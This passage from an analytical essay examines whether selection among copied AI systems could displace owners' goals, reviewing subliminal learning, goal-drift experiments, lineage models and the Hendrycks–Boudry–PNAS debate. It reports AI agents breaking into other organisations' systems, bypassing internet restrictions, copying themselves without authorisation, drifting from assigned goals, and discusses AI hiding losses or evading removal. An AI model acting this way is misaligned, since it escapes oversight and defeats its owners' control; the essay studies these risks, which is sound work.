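Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is roughly what the pessimistic argument predicts, since a company that pauses alone loses its position while its competitors continue.

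Anthropic's charter still states the same purpose, so the decision looks like a change of strategy for the same goal. But a company that had come to care more about growth would have made the same decision, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The company's motive hardly matters for the mix of strategies, because either way one of the few developers with a binding promise to stop no longer had it.

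Developers did stop some work that summer, but for a different reason. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

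On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to change the competition itself by publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

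Later that month, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The company said it was pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also shelved a release planned for October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

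These pauses count against the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, in which competition prevents any leading developer from pausing. OpenAI paused more than once without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. But it paused because it could not control its own systems, and an uncontrolled system endangers its owner as well as everyone else. Even an owner who wants only growth would pause for that reason. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether a developer would give up growth to protect some other goal.

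The exchange between Amodei and Altman is better evidence for foresight, because it concerns the competition as a whole. So far it has produced agreement mainly on evaluators, the easiest step, since accepting them means losing some secrecy and convenience, while a developer that slows down could lose its position. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The release doesn't contradict the essay, which called for coordination and not for Anthropic to stop alone, but the company would have done the same if it had never published the essay.

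Other developers have promised less. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. In his post, Musk gave an endorsement but made no commitment. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used just under half of the computing capacity of the five leading developers it counted. A deal between those two alone would therefore leave the rest free to overtake them.

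The White House brought more of them together on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a special committee of the board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). None of these measures slows training, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

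By early October 2026, the developers had agreed to be monitored but not to slow down. In the example of the two companies, inspectors make a deal easier to keep because they catch cheating sooner. They can do that only after the companies have agreed on a pace, because without an agreed pace there is no cheating to detect.

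## Laboratory tests of copying in AI systems

In the Indian weaving firms, practices that roughly doubled profits hardly spread to rivals, partly because nobody can copy a well-run mill. Anyone who has an AI system's files can copy it within minutes, and researchers can then measure transmission fidelity, or how much of the original's behaviour the copy keeps. However, many of the traits they have studied are trivial, such as a fondness for cats.

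### Routes of copying

Suppose several people want an AI like Ana's. Elif gets its weights and copies them. Farid can't get the weights, so he trains a cheaper model on thousands of answers from Ana's AI. Greta gives an unrelated model Ana's written instructions, or prompt. Bruno's trustees instead need one agent to work for years. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so their agent has to summarise its past work and leave notes for itself.

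Only Elif's copy is exact, but it will pursue Ana's goal only if Elif gives it the same instructions. Prompts, written memory and training on answers are all less reliable. In experiments, the amount lost in copying ranges from almost nothing to almost everything.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a way for a trait to pass from one model to another, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction or any mention of owls, yet it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

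They also ran an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and the result suggests why this can happen. The teacher and the student start with identical weights. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student is then trained only to reproduce three spare outputs of the teacher on images of pure noise. The student still learns to recognise digits. Because both networks started from the same weights, training the student to match the spare outputs apparently moves the rest of its weights towards the teacher's too.

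With language models, the size of the effect depends on training details that seem irrelevant. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a small add-on that restricts weight changes as tightly as possible. The researchers had expected restrictions to limit such side effects. Their explanation is that a preference for cats is a simple change, so a student that can make only simple changes acquires it, while a student with more freedom can memorise the numbers instead. With 500,000 sequences, memorising is harder, and even unrestricted training passed the preference on strongly.

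The 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) that passed on the preference most strongly. When they instead chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, the student picked up almost no preference for owls or dogs.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect exists only with restricted training (LoRA is the usual method). They found it strongest at intermediate levels of restriction and absent in unrestricted training. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate levels to the use of a single learning rate for every level, and with more data they found the effect in unrestricted training too.

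This dispute doesn't affect another finding by Nief and colleagues. They trained students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". Under the same instruction, 98% of one student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Without any instruction, 13% did, not far above the 9% of an untrained model, and under an instruction that called the student Qwen, only 1% did. A student can therefore acquire a trait almost perfectly but show it only in a context like that of its training. Feng's team tested its students under the same standing instruction used in training, so its high figures don't show how often the preference would appear under a different instruction or none.

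Transmission also depends on whether teacher and student come from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. Cloud and colleagues found that their effect largely disappeared when the base models differed. Feng and colleagues later tested this with a million number sequences written by a Qwen teacher. After training, Qwen students named the cat in 57–80% of their answers, while students built on Meta's Llama named it in only a few percent. This was still an increase for Llama, which never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training.

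It is unclear whether anything like an owner's goal could spread this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed for a more complex trait, the belief that AI is superior to humans. But skills can pass from teacher to student, as Feng and colleagues found when they repeated an experiment by Dubiński and others. The teacher had learned to count letters in a text and answered 93% of such questions correctly, compared with 10% for an untrained model. Students given only its answers to ordinary requests also became better at counting letters.

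The trait in the animal experiments begins as an instruction to the teacher model and ends up in the student model's weights. If Ana tells her AI to accumulate as much as possible, and Farid trains a model from the same family on its answers, his model might acquire some tendency to accumulate. Ana's goal would then influence how Farid's money is used, even though he never chose to copy it. Nobody has shown this kind of transfer for a goal like accumulation.

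Some traits also transfer better than others for no obvious reason. With the right learning rate, preferences for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos transferred strongly, but a preference for leopards did not. Traits that transfer easily could therefore become common among models without helping anyone's capital grow. In the Price equation, that change belongs in the transmission term.

### Text passed from agent to agent

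Earlier experiments used chains of text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez, Grgur Kovač and colleagues had models rewrite a text repeatedly, each time working only from the previous version. Whatever the starting text, properties such as toxicity drifted towards levels typical of the model. Open-ended instructions produced stronger drift than narrow ones. In the earlier model of repeated successions, the language model's tendencies correspond to the fixed baseline.

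Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still have the problem. Amr Mohamed and colleagues found in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) that errors accumulated when models repeatedly translated a text between languages. Careful prompts reduced this but did not prevent it.

A chain of this kind loses more than a series of agents that all read the original text. Suppose each agent keeps 95% of what is distinctive about Bruno's instructions in the text it reads. After twenty agents, 36% is left if each works from its predecessor's summary, compared with 95% if all of them read the original deed. The deed is easy to store, so the trustees can avoid most of the loss, provided that the agents give it more weight than the summaries.

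Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection to such a chain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents repeatedly chose how much of their money to give to another agent, which received double. The richest half survived into the next generation, and newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups running GPT-4o did not. The inheritance rules were the same for both, so the difference came from the model that interpreted the strategies. Richard Willis and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the strategies compete in simulated populations. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better again depended on which model had written them.

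### Whether agents keep an assigned goal

An owner who leaves a mandate to an AI needs it to keep the goal as circumstances change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails from colleagues in favour of the opposite goal. The researchers measured how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its assigned goal than it did without such pressure.

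When the instructions only stated the goal, the shortfall was 51 to 93 percentage points for agents with the profit goal and 25 to 37 for agents with the emissions goal. Agents gave up the profit goal more readily, although it favours growth and competition between owners would reward keeping it. The messages on each side were not identical, which may explain the difference. A blunter instruction to pursue the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced the drift considerably.

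In another version of the test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. This closely resembles Bruno's plan to accumulate for forty years and then build a telescope. GPT-4o mini often failed to switch properly after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, even after 64 quarters. When agents failed, they tended to keep old holdings they should have sold. Further tests suggested that agents repeat the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

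If Bruno's AI made this mistake, it would keep accumulating wealth after the forty years ended, and his fortune would grow like Ana's. More wealth would then be managed for growth because an instruction had failed, even though Bruno never changed his mind.

Newer models do better than these four. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with the profit goal, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to it almost perfectly for 30 quarters. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had another model take over with the same instructions and the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The results of similar tests in a simulated emergency room depended heavily on the setting.

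Menon and colleagues also rewrote the standing instructions halfway through, as a new owner might after a takeover. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, although a version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. An AI that keeps acting as it did before would protect Carla's goal after she sold her company, but it would also hinder an heir who wanted to correct a mistake.

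The content of the goal also matters. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents twelve tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check, but the existing code contained comments with arguments against this. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, agents hardly ever broke it. Across three such conflicts, agents mostly abandoned rules that opposed security or privacy, which developers train models to value. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which gave up privacy under pressure.

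Some of this may be good judgement. According to the most forceful comments, auditors had found a serious violation, and a loyal employee might then also stop and assume that the owner would want the rule changed. Still, an owner whose goal conflicts with common trained values seems likely to get less faithful service. If that slows the growth of his capital, the models' values would help determine which owners' goals prevail, even though each model is trying to serve its owner.

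Tests of longer work are more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built computer games over several hours and around a thousand calls to the model, and had to condense their notes several times. Between 96% and 100% of what they did served the assigned task. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its initial plan in about 9% of its work in the last quarter of a run, but all of that work still served the goal. However, the benchmark was designed to measure how well agents build games, not to tempt them away from the task.

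*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) is less favourable to written memory, warning that condensing notes can silently delete an agent's constraints. In its ten-day trial, an agent reproduced a published research result and turned to a human about two dozen times. Bruno's trustees would need the same reliability for forty years, perhaps with nobody left to answer questions about the telescope.

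### Lineages that share one risk

The tests so far measure what a copy keeps. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask which behaviour becomes common when people keep the copies that do well and discard the rest. Their model follows a "lineage", a population of copies that all have the same policy. In each round, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked to send a sensitive document can send it or withhold it.

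Suppose people reward sending the document in 80% of rounds and withholding it in the other 20%, and the same choice is rewarded for all copies in a given round. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves two copies, and the others leave none. The policy can be random, so some copies may send the document while others withhold it. The table shows a lineage over ten rounds, eight of which reward sending.

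| Share of copies that send | Chance that one copy is rewarded | Size of the lineage after ten rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A single copy does best if it always sends the document, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time people reward withholding, after five rounds on average. If f is the share that sends and p is how often people reward sending, the long-run growth rate is

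p × log(2f) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − f))

This is highest when f equals p, so selection favours the lineage whose mix of actions matches how often people reward each action. If people never reward sending a certain kind of document, the best share is zero, which amounts to a firm rule against sending it.

Selection here acts between lineages. A copy that happened to send the document and one that happened to withhold it have the same policy, so keeping one and discarding the other doesn't change what the next copies inherit. The result also depends on the copies sharing a verdict. If each copy faced an independent verdict, luck would average out within the lineage, and always sending would be best. If the copies share a verdict in half the rounds, it is best for about 88% of them to send.

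The rewards need not reflect what the owner wants. Developers often train agents in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether they completed the task. The lineage that always completes the task then grows fastest, whatever rules its developers intended it to follow. It fails only later, when it interacts with people who sometimes reward restraint.

Brennan and colleagues therefore also study a policy that learns from experience by counting how often people have rewarded each action. They call this process socialisation when the rewards come from human judgements. If such an agent starts out undecided and then sees 100 cases in which people reward withholding, its chance of sending falls to about 1%. If it then enters a test environment that rewards only sending, it breaks the rule by sending more than a tenth of the time after 11 cases, and it returns to even odds after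 100. An agent that remembers only its latest 50 cases returns to even odds after 25.

The paper reports tests of related ideas on small neural networks. The results suggest that both the training target and the memory of earlier experience matter, but they do not establish that the same process governs large language models, for which the paper only proposes an experiment. The assumption about extinction is also too strict for software. A company that withdraws a model usually keeps the file, so a lineage with no running copies can come back. After a public failure, a developer would probably retrain the model rather than wait for differences in copying to improve it.

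### A simulated struggle to survive

A March 2026 simulation comes closer to the popular picture of AI systems fighting for survival. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid of 81 squares, where they could move, gather food, trade or attack each other. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died if it ran out.

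When the agents used two units of food per turn, they completed 11 or 12 trades. At five units they completed 29, and at seven only 8. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure produces the most cooperation. But the seven-unit game lasted only 20 turns, and the others lasted about 60. Per turn, the agents traded 0.48 times at five units and 0.40 times at seven, so most of the drop from 29 trades to 8 comes from the shorter game. Nearly every setting also had only one run.

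In another game, food was easy to get and agents could reproduce. They made no attacks, compared with 76 in a similar game without reproduction. They also sent each other messages. Pasichnyk contrasts this with the silence of the earlier games, but agents in those games had no option to send messages. This game was also run only once, on a smaller grid and with fewer turns. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times and produced three offspring.

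The simulation shows almost nothing about selection among owners' goals. Offspring inherited traits such as strength and speed, but the same model made every agent's decisions, so there was no heritable difference in what the agents wanted. No agent had an owner. The grid had no companies, lenders or courts, and agents could not invest savings or hire one another. A market lets participants grow without killing their neighbours, and that kind of growth is what matters for Ana and Dev. Even the level of violence may be due more to the model than to scarcity, since Pasichnyk cites another simulation in which agents running GPT-4o and Gemini had attack rates above 80% when resources were scarce.

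### The fidelity of weights, trained traits and instructions

The table lists rough fidelities derived from the main results. The figures for trained traits assume that the teacher always names the cat and that an untrained model almost never does. The figures for instructions are the share of the agent's conduct that follows the instructions.

| What passes on | Approximate fidelity | Conditions |
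|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | An unaltered copy of the file |
| A simple trained preference | 0.03 to 0.87 | Same base model, 25,800 examples, familiar prompt |
| The same preference in another model family | A few hundredths | A million examples |
| An instruction under opposing pressure | Close to 1 | Most of the newer models, with a clear goal |
| An instruction against trained values | As low as 0 | GPT-5 mini by the ninth task, under pressure |

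For weights, fidelity no longer limits how far selection could go, but identical copies give it no differences to act on.

In the best case, a trained preference passes on with a fidelity of 0.87, compared with about 0.24 from one parent for attitudes to risk in German families. By the formula for repeated successions, selection could accumulate up to 6.7 times the change of a single generation at 0.87, and about a third of that change at 0.24. Even at 0.87, only half of the original difference remains after five rounds of training, each on the previous model's output. These experiments measure what passes on by accident. A developer who wants to preserve a trait can train for it openly and test the result, which should work better.

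A single fidelity figure for instructions would be misleading, because fidelity depends on which agent interprets them and what else it has read. The newest results support trusting a capable agent with a clear goal for some hours of work, but not for a mandate of several decades in which each model would inherit its predecessors' notes. Even if Bruno had his goal trained into a model's weights, as in the lock-in argument, his trustees would have to keep running that model or find a way to pass the goal on whenever they replaced it with a better one.

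## Observed AI systems and the displacement of owners

When Bruno's trustees replace their AI, they will probably compare several models and pick the one that has done best for other funds. Thousands of other owners choose similarly, so people copy some models widely and stop running others. AI systems may therefore undergo selection even while their owners stay the same. If the traits that spread among these systems also influence how the money is used, the systems could displace their owners.

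### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The best-known case for this is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He supports the premise about AI development by going through Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because armies, companies and private users will all adapt models to their own needs. Models also resemble earlier ones because developers copy them, adjust them or imitate their behaviour, and even a model trained from scratch reuses old data and designs. Some models spread more than others because they are useful, or merely look useful. A generation of AI could last minutes, so changes that take thousands of years in animals might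 take one year in AI.

People could intervene at any point, but Hendrycks thinks competition will discourage them. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first. After months without a mistake it stops checking, and later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose ground to less cautious competitors.

In the other premise, "selfish" is a technical term for behaviour that helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more cubs of their own, though they don't understand this effect. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over somebody's job often behaves selfishly in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.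 Among animals, kinship and the exchange of favours can make altruism advantageous, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans from AI that no longer needs them.

Under a definition this broad, a perfectly obedient AI can count as selfish. In one of Hendrycks's examples, responsible companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they do better and spread. But an agent that breaks the law because its owner told it only to avoid getting caught is doing what its owner wants. In that case the owner's lax attitude spreads, so this part of the argument is about selection among owners. Owners are displaced only if the AI systems that spread work against the people they are supposed to serve, for instance by deceiving them.

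### Domestic animals as a model for AI

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The selective breeding of cows and dogs also meets the conditions, and over centuries dog breeders produced many gentle breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a definition that includes deliberate breeding, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

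Biologists call an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated by that criterion. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 is not the offspring of a GPT-4 that outcompeted rival models. AI development is also less like the evolution of wild animals because developers borrow from each other's models and make large changes at once, with some idea of what each change will do.

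Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for killing. The result depends on what the breeders want, so the owners' goals still matter. If Ana chooses an AI that is good at accumulating capital and Dev chooses one that is good with herons, Ana's kind of AI will become more common as her share of capital grows. The AI population would simply reflect the owners' goals and wealth.

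Hendrycks's defenders could reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and have to pay damages. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, costly settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. But plane crashes harm an airline's own customers, whereas an AI that drains a wetland to cut costs harms Dev, so customer demand would give much weaker protection. Boudry and Friederich also rely on regulation and liability law, which would have to provide most of the protection in Dev's case.

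They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and even its designers understand it poorly. They add that breeders bred successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they produced some poisonous potatoes.

A cleverer AI might also work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without any developer noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness, but it is weaker for owners, because selection can also act on dispositions that already exist. If training accidentally leaves a few models with a habit of hiding losses, that habit could spread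 without first having to build up over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selfish ones could well take over.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher argued in PNAS that this condition might soon hold. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Cheating and parasitism appear reliably in ecosystems of simple self-copying programs. In one of these, Tierra, programs competed for memory and processing time.

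They believe AI development is moving from the first kind of scenario towards the second. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because humans chose the programming tests that decide which agents have offspring. Quillette published a version of his essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

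Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI differs from breeding livestock or crops. Farmers select for traits such as milk or large ears of corn, which don't affect the farmer's control, whereas people select AI for intelligence, which may help a system evade their control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that the harm doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain.

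Boudry answered that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI that runs a company can also influence what its owner hears about the company.

Their disagreement about who does the selecting matters more for owners. Müller and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify and copy it. Some users will select for addictiveness or evading filters, whatever the developer wanted. Boudry compares this to the way many farmers and dog owners bred animals without a central plan. He argues that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will turn out alike, just as people's different preferences led to both poodles and greyhounds.

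That holds as long as the breeders want different things. If growth has already put most capital in the hands of people like Ana, thousands of breeders will select for much the same traits. The variety of AI would then shrink along with the variety of owners' goals.

Boudry also wrote a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argued that breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model makes a catastrophic decision once in a million tasks. A hundred thousand tests have less than a 10% chance of catching it, but a million copies doing one task a day would make that decision about once a day. As evidence that the danger is near, they cited findings that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. They acknowledged that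 evolution did not cause this copying, but said the copying could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Müller and colleagues had opened their reply by appealing to precaution, since waiting for certainty could be disastrous if the worst case is the collapse of society. Boudry accepts much of this. He supports strict measures against self-copying AI and thinks some systems will probably escape eventually. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

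Both sides agree that incomplete control could make escaped systems harder to stop. If one copy in 10,000 can evade a removal program that deletes 99% of the others, evasive copies make up about one in 100 of the survivors. This would be selection on the AI's own traits, without any owner choosing them.

A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators could not yet tell one scenario from the other. They proposed checking five properties of a system:

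- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one version to the next;
- whether anything changes them, such as retraining or self-modification;
- whether some versions do better than others, for example in tests or in the market;
- whether it has access to the outside world.

The AI that manages Bruno's telescope fund might have four of the five properties. It keeps notes, rewrites them, has to satisfy the trustees and can make payments, but it cannot start new copies of itself. Rana and Singh would let such a system operate under fixed limits. For instance, it could not rent its own computing power or deploy itself unsupervised, and the trustees would have to test that they could shut it down. These limits are more prohibitions than measured thresholds, and Rana and Singh do not specify how much change or persistence is too much.

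They also suggest that developers record the ancestry of every prompt, memory and modified model. Such records would show which AI traits carry over from one system to the next. To learn whether these traits displace owners' goals, researchers would also need to know who owned each system and how the owner's wealth grew.

### Heredity and variation among published models

Some ancestry records already exist for models that anyone can download. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many of the models' creators state which earlier model they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees and compare related models by recorded traits, such as the licence, the languages and the text of the model's description.

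Models from the same family resembled each other more than unrelated models did, so traits are inherited. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child independently changes 10% of its parent's yes-or-no traits, it differs from the parent in 10% of them, while the two children differ from each other in 18%. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same ways.

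Many changes had a common direction. Multilingual models gave rise to English-only ones, and descriptions became shorter and more standardised. This supports Boudry's picture of breeders who know what they want. But the licences support Müller and colleagues, because they drifted from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, often in violation of the parent model's licence. A licence is a small mandate that a developer attaches to a model, and many of those who copied the models dropped it.

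None of these traits is a value in the relevant sense. A model's licence doesn't indicate how much risk the model takes with Ana's money, and frequent copying on Hugging Face doesn't mean that a model made anyone richer. The study is evidence of fast, directed change among AI models, but it doesn't show whether that change affects owners.

For AI values to displace owners' goals through selection, different owners' systems must also have different values. Many systems are too similar for that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different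 companies.

There is also some direct evidence on models' values, as distinct from their errors. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to work out a scale of preferences for each model. The scales were more alike among more capable models. Answers can depend on how the questions are worded, so they may not predict how an AI would run a fund.

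Both the number of models and their similarity affect the selection term. Suppose owners use two models that differ in caution. If 90% of capital uses one model and 10% the other, the variance in caution is only 36% of what it would be with an even split. If the difference in caution also shrinks to a fifth of its original size, the variance falls by a further factor of 25. Competition can hardly select among AI values when they vary so little.

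A shared bias can still reduce owners' control over their money, even if their shares of wealth don't change. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the language models it tested preferred large-company stocks and often kept their first judgement when given contrary evidence. If every owner used such a model, all of them would end up with more of these stocks than they would have chosen. Selection cannot explain this loss of control, because every owner suffers it equally.

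### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A model can also survive because people are fond of it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because their work depended on the model and others because they liked its warm manner or regarded it as a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a renewed #keep4o campaign. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

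Human demand kept the GPT-4o character in use for about six more months. Hendrycks had predicted that AI systems might take on human traits that appeal to our compassion and so become harder to switch off. GPT-4o didn't have to aim at its own survival, because its users campaigned for it. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, it resembles a cocker spaniel, whose genes spread because people find floppy ears cute.

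The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence of selection than it first appears. Users' attachment probably explains why OpenAI brought the model back so quickly, but OpenAI later removed it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1, another older model with no comparable following. Users couldn't keep a copy of GPT-4o because OpenAI had never published the weights. If it had, a few thousand devoted users could have kept the model running for as long as they liked.

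GPT-4o's character may last longer than the model. OpenAI said that the complaints had influenced its later models and that users could now choose a warmer style. If so, the developer passed on a trait by imitating what customers had liked. In April 2025, OpenAI had acted against a related trait by withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. In both cases the company selected among traits, as a breeder does. Even the most devoted users did not give GPT-4o control of their wealth, so its survival did little to change which goals controlled capital.

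### Humans and AI as one unit

Some biologists think that an owner and an AI may eventually be selected as a single unit. Complex cells began when one microbe joined another, and the two now reproduce as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that humans and AI could form a similar partnership if children inherited copies of their parents' AI algorithms along with their genes. Families whose combination of genes and algorithms worked well would then leave more descendants with the same combination.

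Rainey used an experiment on bacteria to illustrate how selection can act on a partnership. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which look yellow together. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they picked wells at random, the green bacteria grew faster and had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to yellow, both colours survived. No single bacterium is yellow, so the researchers were selecting the mixture.

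*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) argues that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to selection on the two together. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds a version of the argument for companies, which is more relevant to owners. At present, a company can't easily produce another company like itself. If an AI system contained all of the company's routines, training and decisions, somebody could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff to work with it, and the new company would closely resemble the old one. This would overcome Yudkowsky's objection that nobody can copy a chief executive.

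Whether the owner's goal spreads along with the AI's routines depends on who owns the copy. If Ines uses the AI from her forestry company to open ten more companies, all eleven protect old trees. If she sells the system to ten strangers, its routines spread, but the strangers decide whether to protect old trees. Rainey expects such companies to choose and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. If they came to choose shareholders and directors this way too, the strangers might have less say than they expected.

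Rainey warns that nothing guarantees humans the leading role. When complex cells evolved, one partner became the nucleus, the control centre, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. A partner can therefore become indispensable and still lose control, though the comparison does not show how likely that is. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and no existing company reproduces in this way.

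### Four relations between owner and AI

Which of these possibilities would displace owners depends on whose traits both predict growth and carry over. This is the same test used earlier to identify the unit of selection.

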